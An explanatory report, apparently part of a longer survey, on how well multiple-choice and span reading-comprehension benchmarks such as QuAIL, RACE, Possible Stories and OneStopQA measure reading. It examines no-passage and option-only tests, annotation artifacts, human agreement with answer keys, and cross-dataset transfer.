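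The post also gives conflicting rerun figures for BERT. One table lists 53.9% overall and 30.8% on unanswerable questions, and another lists 58.7% and 69.1%. The table above uses the second set because only those figures fit the group's remarks that BERT led everywhere and had been unlucky on unanswerable questions. But the first set resembles BERT's entry on the Text Machine Lab leaderboard, which the group submitted in October 2020, with 53.4% overall and 30.8% on unanswerable questions. The 38-point difference on unanswerable questions is far too big to be random variation. Perhaps the two systems handled the decision to abstain differently, but the group doesn't say.

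The leaderboard also lists much lower scores for the co-occurrence method, 31.1% overall and 35.4% on factual questions, where the paper reported 57.5%. So the finding that simple word counting rivaled BERT on factual questions depends on which score is correct. The reworded questions, which tested the same idea more directly, don't settle it either.

### Rewording the questions

For this test, the researchers trained the systems on ordinary QuAIL questions from all four domains. They then compared the systems' scores on the linguist's 556 reworded fiction questions with those on the original questions about the same passages.

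On the reworded questions, BERT's accuracy fell by 17 points, to 36%, and TriAN's by 11, to 40%. The co-occurrence method fell by only 3, to 42%, which put it in first place. BERT's biggest losses were on questions about characters' beliefs (39 points), causality (27) and the order of events (25). Each type had only about 60 questions, so these figures are rough, but the overall fall is much larger than chance would explain. The rewording seemed not to affect people, whose agreement with the answer key was practically the same on both versions.

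Text Machine Lab read this as evidence that BERT had been relying on word overlap. They argued that in the original data, crowd workers took the wording of correct answers from the passage and made up the distractors, and BERT exploited the difference. The result for the co-occurrence method doesn't fit this explanation well. That method relies only on word overlap, so removing the overlap should have hurt it most, but its accuracy on factual questions fell only from about 55% to 54%. Rogers and colleagues suggest that it "did not have as much to lose", but 55% is over twice the chance level. A good deal of overlap must have remained after the rewording.

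The figures are also consistent with BERT having learned habits of the crowd workers that go beyond shared words, such as how their made-up distractors about a character's feelings tend to sound, which the linguist's versions no longer had. BERT lost only 12 points on facts, where word overlap matters most, and much more on beliefs. The experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations because the linguist changed the wording and the distractors at the same time.

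### Whether BERT already knew the news

QuAIL's designers had hoped that comparing domains would show the effect of pre-training. If parametric knowledge helped BERT, the model should have done better on news and blogs than on fiction and Quora stories, especially on the text-based questions. Text Machine Lab published the breakdown by domain for the original run.

| Domain (BERT's accuracy, %) | All questions | Text-based | World knowledge | Unanswerable |
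|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 52.7 | 38.8 | 58.0 | 68.3 |
| Blogs | 57.0 | 60.5 | 58.3 | 40.0 |
| Fiction | 55.5 | 45.5 | 61.0 | 58.3 |
| User stories | 57.0 | 61.6 | 55.6 | 50.0 |

The text-based scores do not fit the theory. BERT did worst on news, the domain most open to outside knowledge, and best on the user stories, which were supposed to be unique. The gap of about 20 points is too large to attribute to the choice of questions, though it comes from one run. The news and fiction passages were harder for some reason other than whether BERT could have read about the events before.

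The theory may not have applied to BERT. Text Machine Lab notes in its post that BERT was pre-trained on Wikipedia and a collection of books. Books are closer to QuAIL's fiction than to its political news, so fiction might well have been BERT's "exposed" domain. Predicting which passages a model has an advantage on requires knowing what that model was trained on.

Even a clearer result from comparing domains could not have replaced a no-passage test. If a model could answer half of the questions in every domain without reading anything, because the distractors were implausible or the correct options too long, the four domains would get equal scores and the comparison would suggest that there was no problem. The comparison can detect only shortcuts that work better in some domains than others, and it can't separate their effects from those of other differences between the domains. For example,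 BERT got 68% of the unanswerable questions right in the news and 40% in the blogs. The group's explanation was that crowd workers' invented options don't sound like journalists' writing, so they are easier to spot in the news. A no-passage test avoids these problems by comparing a model's answers to the same questions with and without the text.

Rogers and colleagues did not run a no-passage test on BERT or TriAN. They came closest with an LSTM, an older type of neural network, which chose the option most similar to the passage, to the question, or to an average of the two. It scored 35.0% with the passage alone, 39.4% with the question alone and 37.2% with both. The question and options were enough to beat chance by 14 points, and adding the passage lowered the score slightly. The researchers used the combined version in their main table and didn't discuss the difference. A weak model's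 failure to use the passage is little evidence about a strong one, but it was a reason to try the same test on BERT. In 2022, other researchers ran a no-passage test on QuAIL with a stronger model, which answered about half of the questions correctly.

### How often people agreed with the answer key

The researchers tested human performance by giving 180 questions on ten passages to two volunteers, both native English speakers. They avoided crowd workers because pilot tests showed that many would not spend enough time on passages this long. They then measured how well the volunteers' choices agreed with the question writers' answers using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. With four options, two random choices differ about 75% of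 the time, so an alpha of 0.60 means that two sets of answers differ on about 30% of the questions and match on about 70%.

Alpha was 0.60 with all question types mixed. The researchers then split these questions into two sets, one of text-based and unanswerable questions and one of world-knowledge questions.

| Question type | All types mixed | Types separated |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | 0.75 | 0.82 |
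| Order of events | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Character identity | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Unanswerable | 0.25 | 0.83 |
| *Text-based and unanswerable set* | | *0.78* |
| Causality | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Properties of characters | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Beliefs of characters | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| State after the events | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Duration | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| *World-knowledge set* | | *0.70* |
| All questions | 0.60 | |

The most important result is the rise on unanswerable questions from 0.25 to 0.83. People usually recognized that the text didn't contain the answer when that was all they had to decide, but when they also had to allow for answers that were merely likely, they disagreed about where "likely" ended and "not enough information" began.

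The researchers gave two conflicting explanations. In the paper, they suggest that the volunteers treated world-knowledge questions as unanswerable and refused to guess. In the blog post, they suggest that people dislike admitting ignorance and so guessed on the unanswerable questions, or that so many borderline decisions wore them out. Only the blog post's account fits the 0.25, since volunteers who abstained too readily would have got the unanswerable questions right. The paper's account may still explain part of the lower agreement on beliefs. The researchers also worded the fourth option differently in the world-knowledge set, as preferring not to guess rather than as the information being missing.

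The answer key is therefore more reliable for some question types than for others. On facts and causality, it matches what most careful readers would say. On unanswerable questions, it depends on a convention about how much guessing is allowed, and readers who don't share that convention will lose points without having misread anything. On duration, people did not reproduce the key well in either set-up, so those questions may often have no right answer. Unanswerable and duration questions make up four of the 18 questions on each passage. The samples are small, with about 20 questions of each type, but the figures for these two types are weak by a wide margin.

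Text Machine Lab compared the volunteers' alphas with BERT's accuracy and judged BERT close to people on many question types, but the two scales aren't comparable. The volunteers' alpha of 0.75 on facts corresponds to roughly 81% matching answers, against BERT's 60%. On that conversion, BERT beats the volunteers on only two types, duration (61% against 49%) and unanswerable questions (69% against 44%). People could not reproduce the answer key on these types. BERT, unlike the volunteers, had trained on thousands of questions by the same pool of writers. The lab noted that people tend to name a few standard durations, such as "five minutes" but never "six", and that certain words go with certain units, as "life" does with "years". BERT probably beat native speakers on duration by learning these patterns.

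### QuAIL after 2020

The leaderboard, which used hidden test questions, had only two entries when Text Machine Lab last updated it in June 2021, both from the lab itself.

Ashida and Sugawara (2022) reused the reworded questions in *Possible Stories* to compare the difficulty of their own dataset with that of others. They trained DeBERTa-large, a 2021 language model, on RACE, a large collection of school English exams, and tested it on QuAIL's reworded questions with no training on QuAIL. It scored 76.3%, more than twice BERT's 36%, and a smaller version scored 66.2%. DeBERTa-large may have done so well partly because it had never seen a QuAIL question and so could not have picked up the crowd workers' habits, but it was also a much better model than BERT. Ashida and Sugawara list human accuracy on the same questions as 100%, without saying where the figure comes from. That figure is hard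 to reconcile with the alpha of 0.61 that Rogers and colleagues measured on a sample of the questions, which corresponds to people matching the key or each other about 71% of the time.

By then QuAIL had also become training material. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) lists it among the datasets "used in training" for a model called T0. The model was trained on a large collection of datasets rephrased as written instructions, to see whether it could then handle tasks it had not trained on. One template gives the model the passage, the question and four lettered options, and the model learns to complete "The correct answer is" with the right letter. The collection, known as P3, is public, and other groups have reused it. *SPT* (2022), for instance, describes training on a sample of the 31 datasets in the part of P3 used to train T0.

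QuAIL is still in use. *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* (Chanda, Sureka and colleagues, November 2026) proposes a method for dividing a fixed training budget among many tasks, and 13 of the 309 tasks in its pool are versions of QuAIL with different templates. Some require the letter of the answer and others its text. The pool also contains SQuAD, RACE and CosmosQA. The method gives less weight to tasks that resemble each other, as 13 versions of one dataset are bound to, so a model may not be trained much on QuAIL.

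Anyone who tests a current model on QuAIL has to ask whether it trained on the dataset, and for most commercial models there is no way to find out. The Hugging Face copy includes the validation questions and the 556 reworded ones as well as the training set, so a model could have already seen the test questions. Even a model that trained only on the training questions could easily have learned how these writers phrase a correct answer, how long they make it, and when they tend to expect "not enough information".

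## Removing the passage from RACE, CosmosQA, QuAIL and Possible Stories

QuAIL's designers never tested their strongest models without the passages, so it was unclear how many questions a good model could answer without reading them. Ashida and Sugawara ran that test in 2022 on QuAIL, RACE, CosmosQA and their own dataset, Possible Stories. RACE takes its questions from English exams for Chinese middle and high school students, and CosmosQA asks questions that require common sense about short texts. Possible Stories has 4,533 questions about 1,313 very short stories. All four datasets are multiple-choice, with four options per question.

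Ashida and Sugawara trained DeBERTa-large on each dataset with the full input, without the passage, without the question, and with only the options. Training on thousands of reduced inputs lets the model learn whatever clues remain in them. The scores therefore roughly measure how much a model can exploit those clues in each dataset, and a model that works from a prompt alone may exploit them less.

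| Dataset | Full input (%) | No passage (%) | No question (%) | Options only (%) | Above-chance accuracy left without the passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuAIL | 81.7 | 51.8 | 58.3 | 39.6 | 47% |
| RACE | 87.9 | 60.1 | 69.8 | 46.6 | 56% |
| CosmosQA | 87.8 | 72.5 | 59.4 | 57.2 | 76% |
| Possible Stories | 88.5 | 86.4 | 33.4 | 29.1 | 97% |

The last column is this report's calculation from the paper's figures. Random guessing earns 25% with or without a passage, so the calculation subtracts 25 points from both scores before dividing: (no passage − 25) / (full input − 25). For QuAIL that is 26.8 / 56.7, or 47%. A model can use information it doesn't need, as Srikanth and Rudinger's rewritten premises suggested, so the 47% is not the share of questions on which the model ignored the passage. But a model that did ignore the passage would get the same credit for the questions it can answer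 without it.

QuAIL does best, and slightly better than the table suggests, because a model that learns to avoid "not enough information" can score about 30% by guessing. With a chance baseline of 30% instead of 25%, about 42% of the above-chance accuracy remains without the passage. That is still a lot for a dataset whose designers chose obscure fiction and personal stories so that models could not answer from prior knowledge. Implausible distractors, like the ones for the werewolf's bite, probably explain more of it than any knowledge of the stories.

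The "no question" column shows a different weakness. On RACE, DeBERTa-large picked the right answer 70% of the time from the passage and options alone. Exam writers often make the wrong options false or irrelevant to the text, so choosing the option that the passage best supports often works. CosmosQA is the most vulnerable to guessing from the options alone, with the model keeping more than half of its above-chance accuracy when it sees neither the passage nor the question.

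### Why Possible Stories hardly needs its stories

Ashida and Sugawara designed their dataset to remove annotation artifacts from the options. They cut the last sentence from published five-sentence stories. Crowd workers wrote new endings, and the researchers kept three alongside the original. Workers then wrote up to four questions per story, each with exactly one of the four endings as its answer, and three more workers checked each question.

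In one story, Cindy plants vegetables, knows there are hungry groundhogs nearby, and puts up a short fence. In the four endings, the groundhogs climb over and eat the seedlings, something other than ground animals eats the vegetables, Cindy adds spikes and they work, or no groundhogs get in and the harvest is good. One question asks what would happen if there were other hungry animals, and another asks for the best outcome for the crops. The good harvest is the right answer to the second question but a distractor for the first, so its wording alone can't show whether it is correct.

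This worked, as DeBERTa-large scored 29.1% with only the options, barely above chance. The few points above chance may come from workers choosing which endings to ask about, since some endings are easier to write a question for. The researchers also tested whether each word in the options appeared in correct answers more often than expected. In Possible Stories, 12 words passed a 1% significance test and none passed a stricter one that allows for the number of words tested. In CosmosQA, 421 words passed the first test and 84 passed the second. Part of that gap arises because CosmosQA has about seven times as many training questions, and a larger sample makes smaller biases detectable. The option-only scores, 29% for Possible Stories and 57% for CosmosQA, are the better comparison.

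The same design makes the story nearly useless for choosing an answer. All four endings have to be possible continuations of the story, so only the question can single one out. For example, anyone can pick the best outcome for Cindy's crops without knowing that she put up a fence. Ashida and Sugawara tested a version of DeBERTa-large that had trained on RACE but not on their dataset, and it scored 60.2% with the stories and 58.1% without them. A simple method that picked the ending most similar in meaning to the rest of the input scored 37.3% with the story and 47.1% without it, presumably because the story diluted the question.

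One worker told the researchers that it was practically impossible to write a question nobody could answer without the passage, unless the readers were small children. Ashida and Sugawara acknowledge that their questions and options may still contain clues. They set out to test common sense about situations, which doesn't require much reading, and their dataset may well do that. But a score of 88.5% is very weak evidence of reading comprehension when the same model scores 86.4% without the passage.

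Possible Stories resists shortcuts by keeping the options fixed and changing the question. To make the passage necessary, a designer would have to keep the question fixed and change the passage. Raina and colleagues used a dataset that happens to do this. It consists of 200 recorded speeches for or against 50 controversial topics, and the question is which side the speaker takes. Each topic has equal numbers of speeches on both sides, so knowing about the topic doesn't help, and a system without the passage scored exactly 50%, which is chance. With the transcript, a system trained on school exams reached only 65%. It did almost as well with just the first fifth of the transcript (64.5%) but scored 52.5% with just the last fifth, since speakers tend to announce their side early.

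### Measuring one question at a time

An average of 60% without the passage could mean that the model knows the answer to some questions and has no idea about the rest, or that it can rule out one bad distractor in nearly every question. A test designer needs to know which to fix the questions. *World Knowledge in Multiple Choice Reading Comprehension* (Liusie, Raina and Gales, 2022) proposed two measures for individual questions.

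A multiple-choice system assigns each option a probability p, and the four probabilities add up to 1. The *entropy* of these probabilities, in bits, measures how undecided the system is:

H = −Σ p × log₂ p

The *effective number of options* converts this into something easier to read:

N = 2^H

If all four options have a probability of 0.25, H is 2 and N is 4, so the system is choosing among four options. If two options have a probability of 0.5 each, H is 1 and N is 2. If the system is certain, H is 0 and N is 1.

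To calculate N without the passage, Liusie and his two co-authors trained a system that was never given passages. They also measured the *information gained from the passage*, which is H for that system minus H for an ordinary system that is given the passage. The table applies both measures to two exam questions, using probabilities invented for illustration. One question, from Liusie and his co-authors, is "Mina's sister's name is", with the options Sue, Emma, Jenny and David, and its passage mentions "her sister Emma". The other, from Raina and colleagues, is about a charity, and its obvious answer is "sick children".

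| Question | Correct option | Three distractors | H | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mina's sister, no passage | 0.33 | 0.33, 0.33, 0 | 1.58 | 3.0 |
| Mina's sister, with passage | 0.97 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.24 | 1.2 |
| Charity, no passage | 0.91 | 0.03, 0.03, 0.03 | 0.58 | 1.5 |
| Charity, with passage | 0.97 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.24 | 1.2 |

Without the passage, a system can rule out David as a sister's name in the Mina question, which leaves three effective options. The passage then supplies 1.34 bits (1.58 − 0.24), compared with only 0.34 bits for the charity question. The Mina question therefore tests reading despite its wasted distractor, while the charity question hardly does.

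Both measures track confidence, not correctness, so a system that is sure of a wrong answer also has an N near 1. After the researchers adjusted the probabilities to match how often the systems were right, accuracy rose steadily as N fell. A small number of questions had a negative information gain, meaning that the passage made the system less sure. The no-passage system did badly on these questions, and the researchers' explanation is that the passage contradicted what people would normally expect. Such questions are good tests of reading, but a designer who kept only the questions with the largest gain would discard them.

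### Whether people can use the same shortcuts

Liusie and colleagues ran the measures on RACE++, which extends RACE with college-level questions, and then tested three graduate students on some of the questions. The students answered the 100 questions with the lowest N and the 100 with the highest without seeing the passages. They also answered the 50 questions with the largest information gain and the 50 with the smallest, first without the passage and then with it.

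| Questions | People | System |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest N, no passage | 91.7% correct | 99.0% correct |
| Highest N, no passage | 31.7% correct | 24.3% correct |
| Largest gain, effect of adding the passage | +69 points | +68 points |
| Smallest gain, effect of adding the passage | +25 points | +3 points |

(The paper's text gives slightly different gains for people, 71 and 22 points.) When the system was confident without the passage, people could nearly always answer without it too, so the shortcut on these questions is ordinary knowledge rather than a pattern only a machine could detect. Exam candidates can use the same shortcut. However, the volunteers were graduate students, and RACE++ is for people learning English, who may know less.

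The bottom row is harder to interpret. The passages raised people's scores by 25 points but the system's by only 3. The system may have learned habits of the exam writers that the volunteers couldn't use. Some of these questions may also have been too hard for it, leaving it as uncertain with the passage as without it.

*STARC* (Berzak, Malmaud and Levy, 2020) reports an earlier experiment with a different result. In a no-passage test on RACE, crowd workers got about 39% right and the language model RoBERTa got 47%, but both were right on only 18% of the questions. That is the overlap expected if their correct guesses were unrelated (0.39 × 0.47 ≈ 18%), as they seem to have been across the whole dataset. The two results are compatible, because Liusie and colleagues picked the extremes from over 5,000 questions, while Berzak and colleagues used a broad sample in which many correct guesses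 were luck. Shared knowledge probably explains why people and models guess the most guessable questions correctly, and something else explains many of their other correct guesses.

### Whether the shortcut carries over to other datasets

A no-passage system that had learned only the habits of one dataset's writers should fail on a different dataset. To test this, Liusie and colleagues trained separate no-passage systems on RACE++, CosmosQA and ReClor, a dataset of logical reasoning questions for graduate students, and tested each on all three. They used ELECTRA-large, a model of about the same generation as DeBERTa-large.

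| Training data, no passages | RACE++ (%) | CosmosQA (%) | ReClor (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RACE++ | 57.3 | 54.0 | 34.8 |
| CosmosQA | 38.7 | 68.5 | 27.8 |
| ReClor | 31.3 | 33.1 | 51.8 |
| *Same dataset, with passages* | *85.0* | *84.5* | *69.8* |

The share of above-chance accuracy that remains without the passage is 54% for RACE++, 73% for CosmosQA and 60% for ReClor. For RACE and CosmosQA, these figures are close to the DeBERTa-large results, which is reassuring because the two groups used different models.

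The system trained on RACE++ scored 54% on CosmosQA, and the researchers concluded that it had learned a real skill, unrelated to comprehension, rather than just the biases of one dataset. That seems right but incomplete. The system reached about two thirds of the above-chance accuracy of one trained on CosmosQA, but transfer in the other direction was much weaker. The CosmosQA system scored 68.5% on CosmosQA but 38.7% on RACE++, so a good part of what it had learned was specific to CosmosQA, which fits that dataset's high option-only score. The system trained on ReClor did only slightly better than chance on the other datasets, though it had fewer than 5,000 questions to learn from.

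Transfer doesn't prove that the skill is common sense, either, because writers of different datasets can share habits. QuAIL's crowd workers wrote longer correct answers to questions about causes, and if exam writers do the same, a preference for long options would transfer just as well as knowledge of the world. Raina and colleagues tested a similar system on DREAM, a set of English exam questions about dialogues with three options each, and it scored 46%, compared with 33% by chance.

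### Writing the distractors to a plan

Berzak and colleagues tried to reduce guessing with STARC, an annotation scheme that specifies how each of the four answer options, including the wrong ones, must relate to the passage. One of their questions asks for the purpose of the 1961 Convention on Drugs, and the passage is about Bolivia's right to let its indigenous people chew coca leaves.

| Option | What it has to be | Example |
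|---|---|---|
| A | The correct answer, preferably not in the passage's words | Regulating international drugs policy |
| B | A plausible misreading of the part that contains the answer | Discussing whether indigenous Bolivians may chew coca |
| C | Something from another part of the passage that doesn't answer the question | Discussing the status of Bolivia's constitution |
| D | Plausible, but with no support in the passage | Negotiating extradition agreements for traffickers |

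Under the scheme, the four options should also be similar in length and either all phrased alike or all phrased differently, so that the right one doesn't stand out. The researchers used it to create OneStopQA, a dataset of 486 questions on 30 *Guardian* articles, with each article in three levels of difficulty. Before finishing the dataset, they had crowd workers guess the answers without reading the text, and flagged any question that more than 60% of them got right.

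| RoBERTa-large (accuracy, %) | RACE | OneStopQA |
|---|---|---|
| Full input | 82.9 | 86.0 |
| No passage | 47.1 | 37.2 |
| No question | 60.8 | 68.8 |
| Options only | 40.0 | 34.7 |

Without the passage, models keep 38% of their above-chance accuracy on RACE and 20% on OneStopQA. OneStopQA's advantage may come partly from the amount of training data. RoBERTa trained on nearly 88,000 RACE questions but only 18 OneStopQA articles in each run, so it had far less opportunity to learn the habits of OneStopQA's writers. When the question was removed instead of the passage, OneStopQA was easier to guess than RACE. Three of its four options relate to something in the passage, but only the correct one, A, has to be a true answer to any question, and a model can often identify it on that basis.

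The researchers had marked the part of each passage that contains the answer, so they could also check whether the model was using it. When they deleted only that part, accuracy fell from 86% to 41%, almost as low as with no passage. When they deleted everything else, accuracy was 87%. This is better evidence of reading than a low no-passage score because it shows which sentences the answer depended on.

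RACE's no-passage score depends on the model. RoBERTa got 47% without the passage in 2020, and DeBERTa-large got 60% two years later, while the score with the passage rose only from 83% to 88%. OneStopQA's 37% also comes from RoBERTa, so it may be out of date.

Berzak and colleagues also asked people to judge whether each question had exactly one right answer. For 18% of the RACE questions, all three judges agreed that it didn't, compared with 3% for OneStopQA. From this they estimated that no reader should be able to score above about 89% on RACE.

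### Current language models without the passage

The newest models have passed that limit. In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 96% on RACE. Perhaps the judges were too strict about which questions were faulty, or the model is better than they were at guessing which answer an exam writer intended. RACE has also been public since 2017, so a recent model may have seen its questions and answers in training. The score alone doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

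When Eltahir and colleagues removed the passages from RACE, eleven models lost an average of 43% of their accuracy. The models averaged about 91% with the passage, so they must have averaged about 52% without it. Unlike DeBERTa-large, they had no special training for the test. They answered without writing out any reasoning. On QuALITY, which has much longer passages, the loss was 56%, but there the researchers had first removed the questions that models could answer without the passage.

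Their main proposal is to make old benchmarks harder by *answer pooling*. They take several questions about the same passage, mix all the options into one list, and have the model assign an answer to each question. Four RACE questions give 16 options, so the chance of guessing any one answer falls from 25% to about 6%. On RACE, pooling lowered the score of Gemini 3.8 Flash by 3 points and that of the small model Qwen2.5-7B by 26. The researchers call this loss the *elimination credit*, meaning the points a model had gained by ruling out weak distractors.

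Pooling did much less to stop models from answering without the passage. The models averaged about 76% on the pooled version, and removing the passage cut that score by 37%, to about 48%, close to the 52% for ordinary multiple choice. So weak distractors can't be the main reason that models do well on RACE without reading. Either the right answer is recognizable on its own, or the longer list also helps the models, since 16 options about one text reveal a good deal about it.

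A model can also score about 50% on RACE while making almost no use of the passage. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (Ok and Lee, 2026) tested 21 small open models with the passage either before or after the question and options. The models averaged 74% on the middle school questions and 69% on the high school ones with the passage first, but 50% and 49% with it last. Across the study's four datasets, scores with the passage last were about the same as scores with no passage. These models process text from left to right, and their internal representation of each word can draw only on the words before it. When the options come first, the model encodes them before it reaches the passage, and has to compare them with the passage in one step at the end. Repeating the options after the passage raised the scores to 64% and 60%. Without a no-passage score for comparison, a developer who saw 49% would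 probably conclude that the model understood the passage poorly, when it was making almost no use of the text.

### Answering from the options alone

Large language models can also beat a simple baseline without seeing the question. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, gave four open models only the answer options from three benchmarks that have no passages. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the model beat a baseline that always chooses the most common answer letter. To check for memorization, the researchers showed the models questions with four identical copies of the right answer, so that only a model that remembered the correct letter could do well. Hardly any combination beat the baseline. This rules out only memorization of the letters, because a model may remember an answer's wording without its letter.

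The researchers also had the models judge each option separately as true or false. On two of the benchmarks, the models scored lower this way than when they saw all four options together, so they were using comparisons between the options. A third benchmark, HellaSwag, had the highest option-only score, 58.5%. People wrote its correct answers and a model wrote its distractors, and the difference in style may have been enough to identify the correct answers.

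Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, extended this to 27 models and 15 benchmarks, including RACE. They compared a model's accuracy when it sees the options before reasoning with its accuracy when it has to write the answer itself, and defined exploitation as

E = (A_options − 1/k) − A_free × (k − 1)/k

where k is the number of options. A model that knows the answer to 60% of questions and guesses the rest should get 70% with four options (60 plus a quarter of 40). If it actually gets 90%, then E is 0.20. Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher with the options than without them, far more than guessing can account for. The grading may exaggerate this, because a free answer had to match the reference, and a correct answer in different words could fail. These figures also cover all the benchmarks together, most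 of which test mathematics, science or general knowledge, so they say little about RACE in particular.

Two remedies helped only partly. When models saw only the answer options, replacing one option with a version of "none of the above" cut the reasoning models' lead over other models from 12.6 points to 5.3. But the reasoning models then chose that option 56% of the time, although it was correct 25% of the time, apparently because they treated the exercise as a trick question. Using ten options instead of four, with harder distractors, often reduced exploitation of shortcuts, but not reliably.

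*No Question, No Passage, No Problem* (2025) reports that commercial models beat the same kind of baseline on five reading comprehension benchmarks when given only the answer options. It also tested two deliberate strategies, eliminating distractors one by one and imagining a passage that would make an option correct. The strategies' accuracy closely tracked the option-only scores, which the paper interprets as evidence that models succeed by genuine reasoning. This is suggestive at best, since two methods can be equally accurate without working the same way.

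### Whether reasoning about the options excuses the score

Balepur and colleagues later made a more careful case for this view. They ran 12 models on three benchmarks and sorted the models' written reasoning by strategy. With only the options to go on, models often inferred the missing question. They also recalled facts about the options, ruled out false ones and noticed what several had in common. Some used shallow cues, such as picking 1.5 because it looked like the messiest number, but these were more common in wrong answers than in right ones. Longer reasoning barely raised the option-only scores. The researchers argue that success on partial input therefore does not always indicate a flaw in the data or the model.

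The guessed question matched the original for 83% of right answers and 9% of wrong ones. This gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 9% was almost bound to be low. A model that answers its guessed question with a wrong option has nearly always guessed a different question, since the original has a different answer. The 83% is more informative and suggests that most of the correct choices involved working out what the question was.

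This is a reasonable defence for a science exam, because a model that infers the missing question and answers it has used some of the knowledge that the exam tests. The defence largely fails for a reading test, which is meant to measure how well someone gets information from a particular text, and here the text is missing. A model that works out that Mina's sister can't be called David has reasoned well, and so has a reader who realizes that the best outcome for Cindy is a good harvest, but neither has shown that they can read the story. The model isn't cheating, and perhaps the question writers weren't careless, but points scored without the passage still don't measure reading.

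How a designer should respond to high no-passage scores depends on whether models are exploiting artifacts or using common sense. If models were only exploiting artifacts, balancing the length and wording of the options would be enough. Possible Stories did that about as thoroughly as anyone has, and the no-passage score was still 86%. Harder distractors help more when they come from the passage, as in OneStopQA, because common sense can't rule them out.

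A designer can also keep the questions and change the scoring. Cho, So and Lee (2026), in *Choices Speak Louder than Questions*, propose a score that isolates how much the question shifts the model's probabilities. They report that this score stays stable when they alter the options, whereas conventional probability-based scores are sensitive to superficial features of the options. Liusie and colleagues' information gain similarly measures how much the passage changes the model's confidence, so it would have to be combined with a check that the model became confident of the right answer.

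## Mixing sources of text: MRQA, new SQuAD test sets and a seven-source experiment

Better distractors and better scoring leave the passages unchanged. A designer can also draw the passages from several domains instead of one. There are two reasons to do this, which are easy to confuse.

One reason to mix sources is to keep a model from learning the cues of a single source. In a Wikipedia biography, the first date after a person's name is nearly always the date of birth. A model that trains only on Wikipedia questions can learn this rule and use it to answer "When was she born?" without understanding the sentence. The rule is useless for a short story or a product review, so it helps less on a mixed dataset. The other reason is to lower the chance that the facts appeared in the model's training data.

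A dataset can have varied styles without having unfamiliar facts, or unfamiliar facts without varied styles. Passages from Wikipedia, newspapers and textbooks differ in style, but their facts are all over the web, and a large model will know many of them. A thousand unpublished letters by one person would contain facts that no model knows, but they would share a single style, with cues that are easy to pick up. Whether a model has already seen the facts depends on its training data as well as on the dataset, and this has become a bigger worry than variety. Around 2019, researchers usually trained a model on a benchmark's own questions before testing it, which gave it thousands of chances to learn the cues. They now mostly test models with only a prompt, and the models know far more.

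In their survey, Rogers and colleagues note that researchers use "domain" to mean a topic, a genre or simply the place the data came from. A dataset called MMQA counts as multi-domain because it covers tourism, history, diseases and other topics, but all its passages are web articles. The six domains of SubjQA, covered in the next section, are all kinds of review. Covering several topics within one genre does little to weaken the cues of that genre.

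### Training on some datasets and testing on others

In *MultiQA*, Talmor and Berant (2019) measured how much a model's accuracy depends on the dataset it trained on. They used ten span-selection datasets with passages from Wikipedia, news articles and web-search snippets. They trained models on 75,000 questions from one dataset and tested them on the others. Even after training on the best of the other datasets, exact-match accuracy was on average 31.5% lower than after training on the target dataset itself. For example, on NewsQA, which asks about CNN articles, BERT got 46.0% after training on NewsQA and 31.8% after training on SQuAD.

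Mixed training made the choice of dataset matter less. A model trained on 15,000 questions from each of five datasets came within 3.7%, on average, of a model trained on the single dataset that best suited the target. On a version of SQuAD with a misleading sentence added to the end of each passage, a larger mixed model scored 73.1 F1, while the same type of model without mixed training scored 66.3. Mixing could have weakened reliance on cues like word overlap, but the mixed model had also seen several times as many questions.

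The TriviaQA comparison best isolates the effect of the text, because the same trivia questions come with Wikipedia pages in one version and Google snippets in another. On the Wikipedia version, BERT scored 50.1% after training on Wikipedia pages and 43.3% after training on snippets. On the snippet version, it scored 60.7% after training on snippets and 48.4% after training on Wikipedia pages. These gaps of about 7 and 12 points therefore came from the passages.

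These experiments provide less evidence about exposure. Talmor and Berant suggest that BERT works best on text that resembles its general training text (Wikipedia and books) or is part of it. On TriviaQA, it beat an older model, DocQA, by 8.5 points with Wikipedia pages and by only 1.8 with Google snippets. But its lead was also 9.5 points on NewsQA, although it had not trained on a news collection, and only 1.7 on HotpotQA, which uses Wikipedia. Even where the pattern holds, BERT may have been used to Wikipedia's style without recalling its facts, and only a test without passages could separate the two.

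A competition the same year applied this kind of test to more datasets. Fisch, Talmor and colleagues (2019), in *MRQA 2019 Shared Task* (MRQA stands for Machine Reading for Question Answering), converted 18 datasets to one format, with every answer a stretch of the passage. Teams trained their systems on six datasets, including SQuAD, NewsQA and TriviaQA. The organizers scored the systems on the other 12, whose passages included biomedical abstracts, film plots, school exams and lecture transcripts. Teams could see sample questions from six of the 12 and did not know what the other six were.

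The winning system, from the Chinese company Baidu, averaged 72.5 F1 on the 12 held-out datasets, 10.7 points above the organizers' BERT baseline. On the six training datasets it averaged 84.1. The gap of nearly 12 points is a poor measure of how much unfamiliar text lowered the score, because the held-out datasets also had different kinds of questions and varied a lot in difficulty. The system scored 89.0 on template questions about very short Wikipedia passages, and 53.5 on RACE with the answer options removed. The six secret datasets were easier for it than the six that teams could sample, with averages of 76.1 and 68.9.

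MRQA offers little protection against parametric knowledge. Four of the 12 held-out datasets take their passages from Wikipedia. Systems were not trained to answer questions on the held-out datasets, but their underlying language models may already have learned the facts in them. Every system also received the passage, so the scores can't be used to tell what it would have answered without one.

### Changing the text and nothing else

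*The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (Miller, Krauth and colleagues, 2020) avoids most of these complications by keeping SQuAD's procedure and changing the source. The researchers used the same interface, instructions and worker requirements, and matched the lengths of the passages. Each of their four new test sets has roughly 8,000 to 10,000 questions. To check the procedure, they built one set from Wikipedia articles that SQuAD had not used. The other three use *New York Times* articles from 2015, Reddit posts from January 2016, and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products.

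The researchers ran more than 100 models from the SQuAD leaderboard on the new sets. For comparison, they answered about 1,000 questions from each set themselves, after 500 practice questions.

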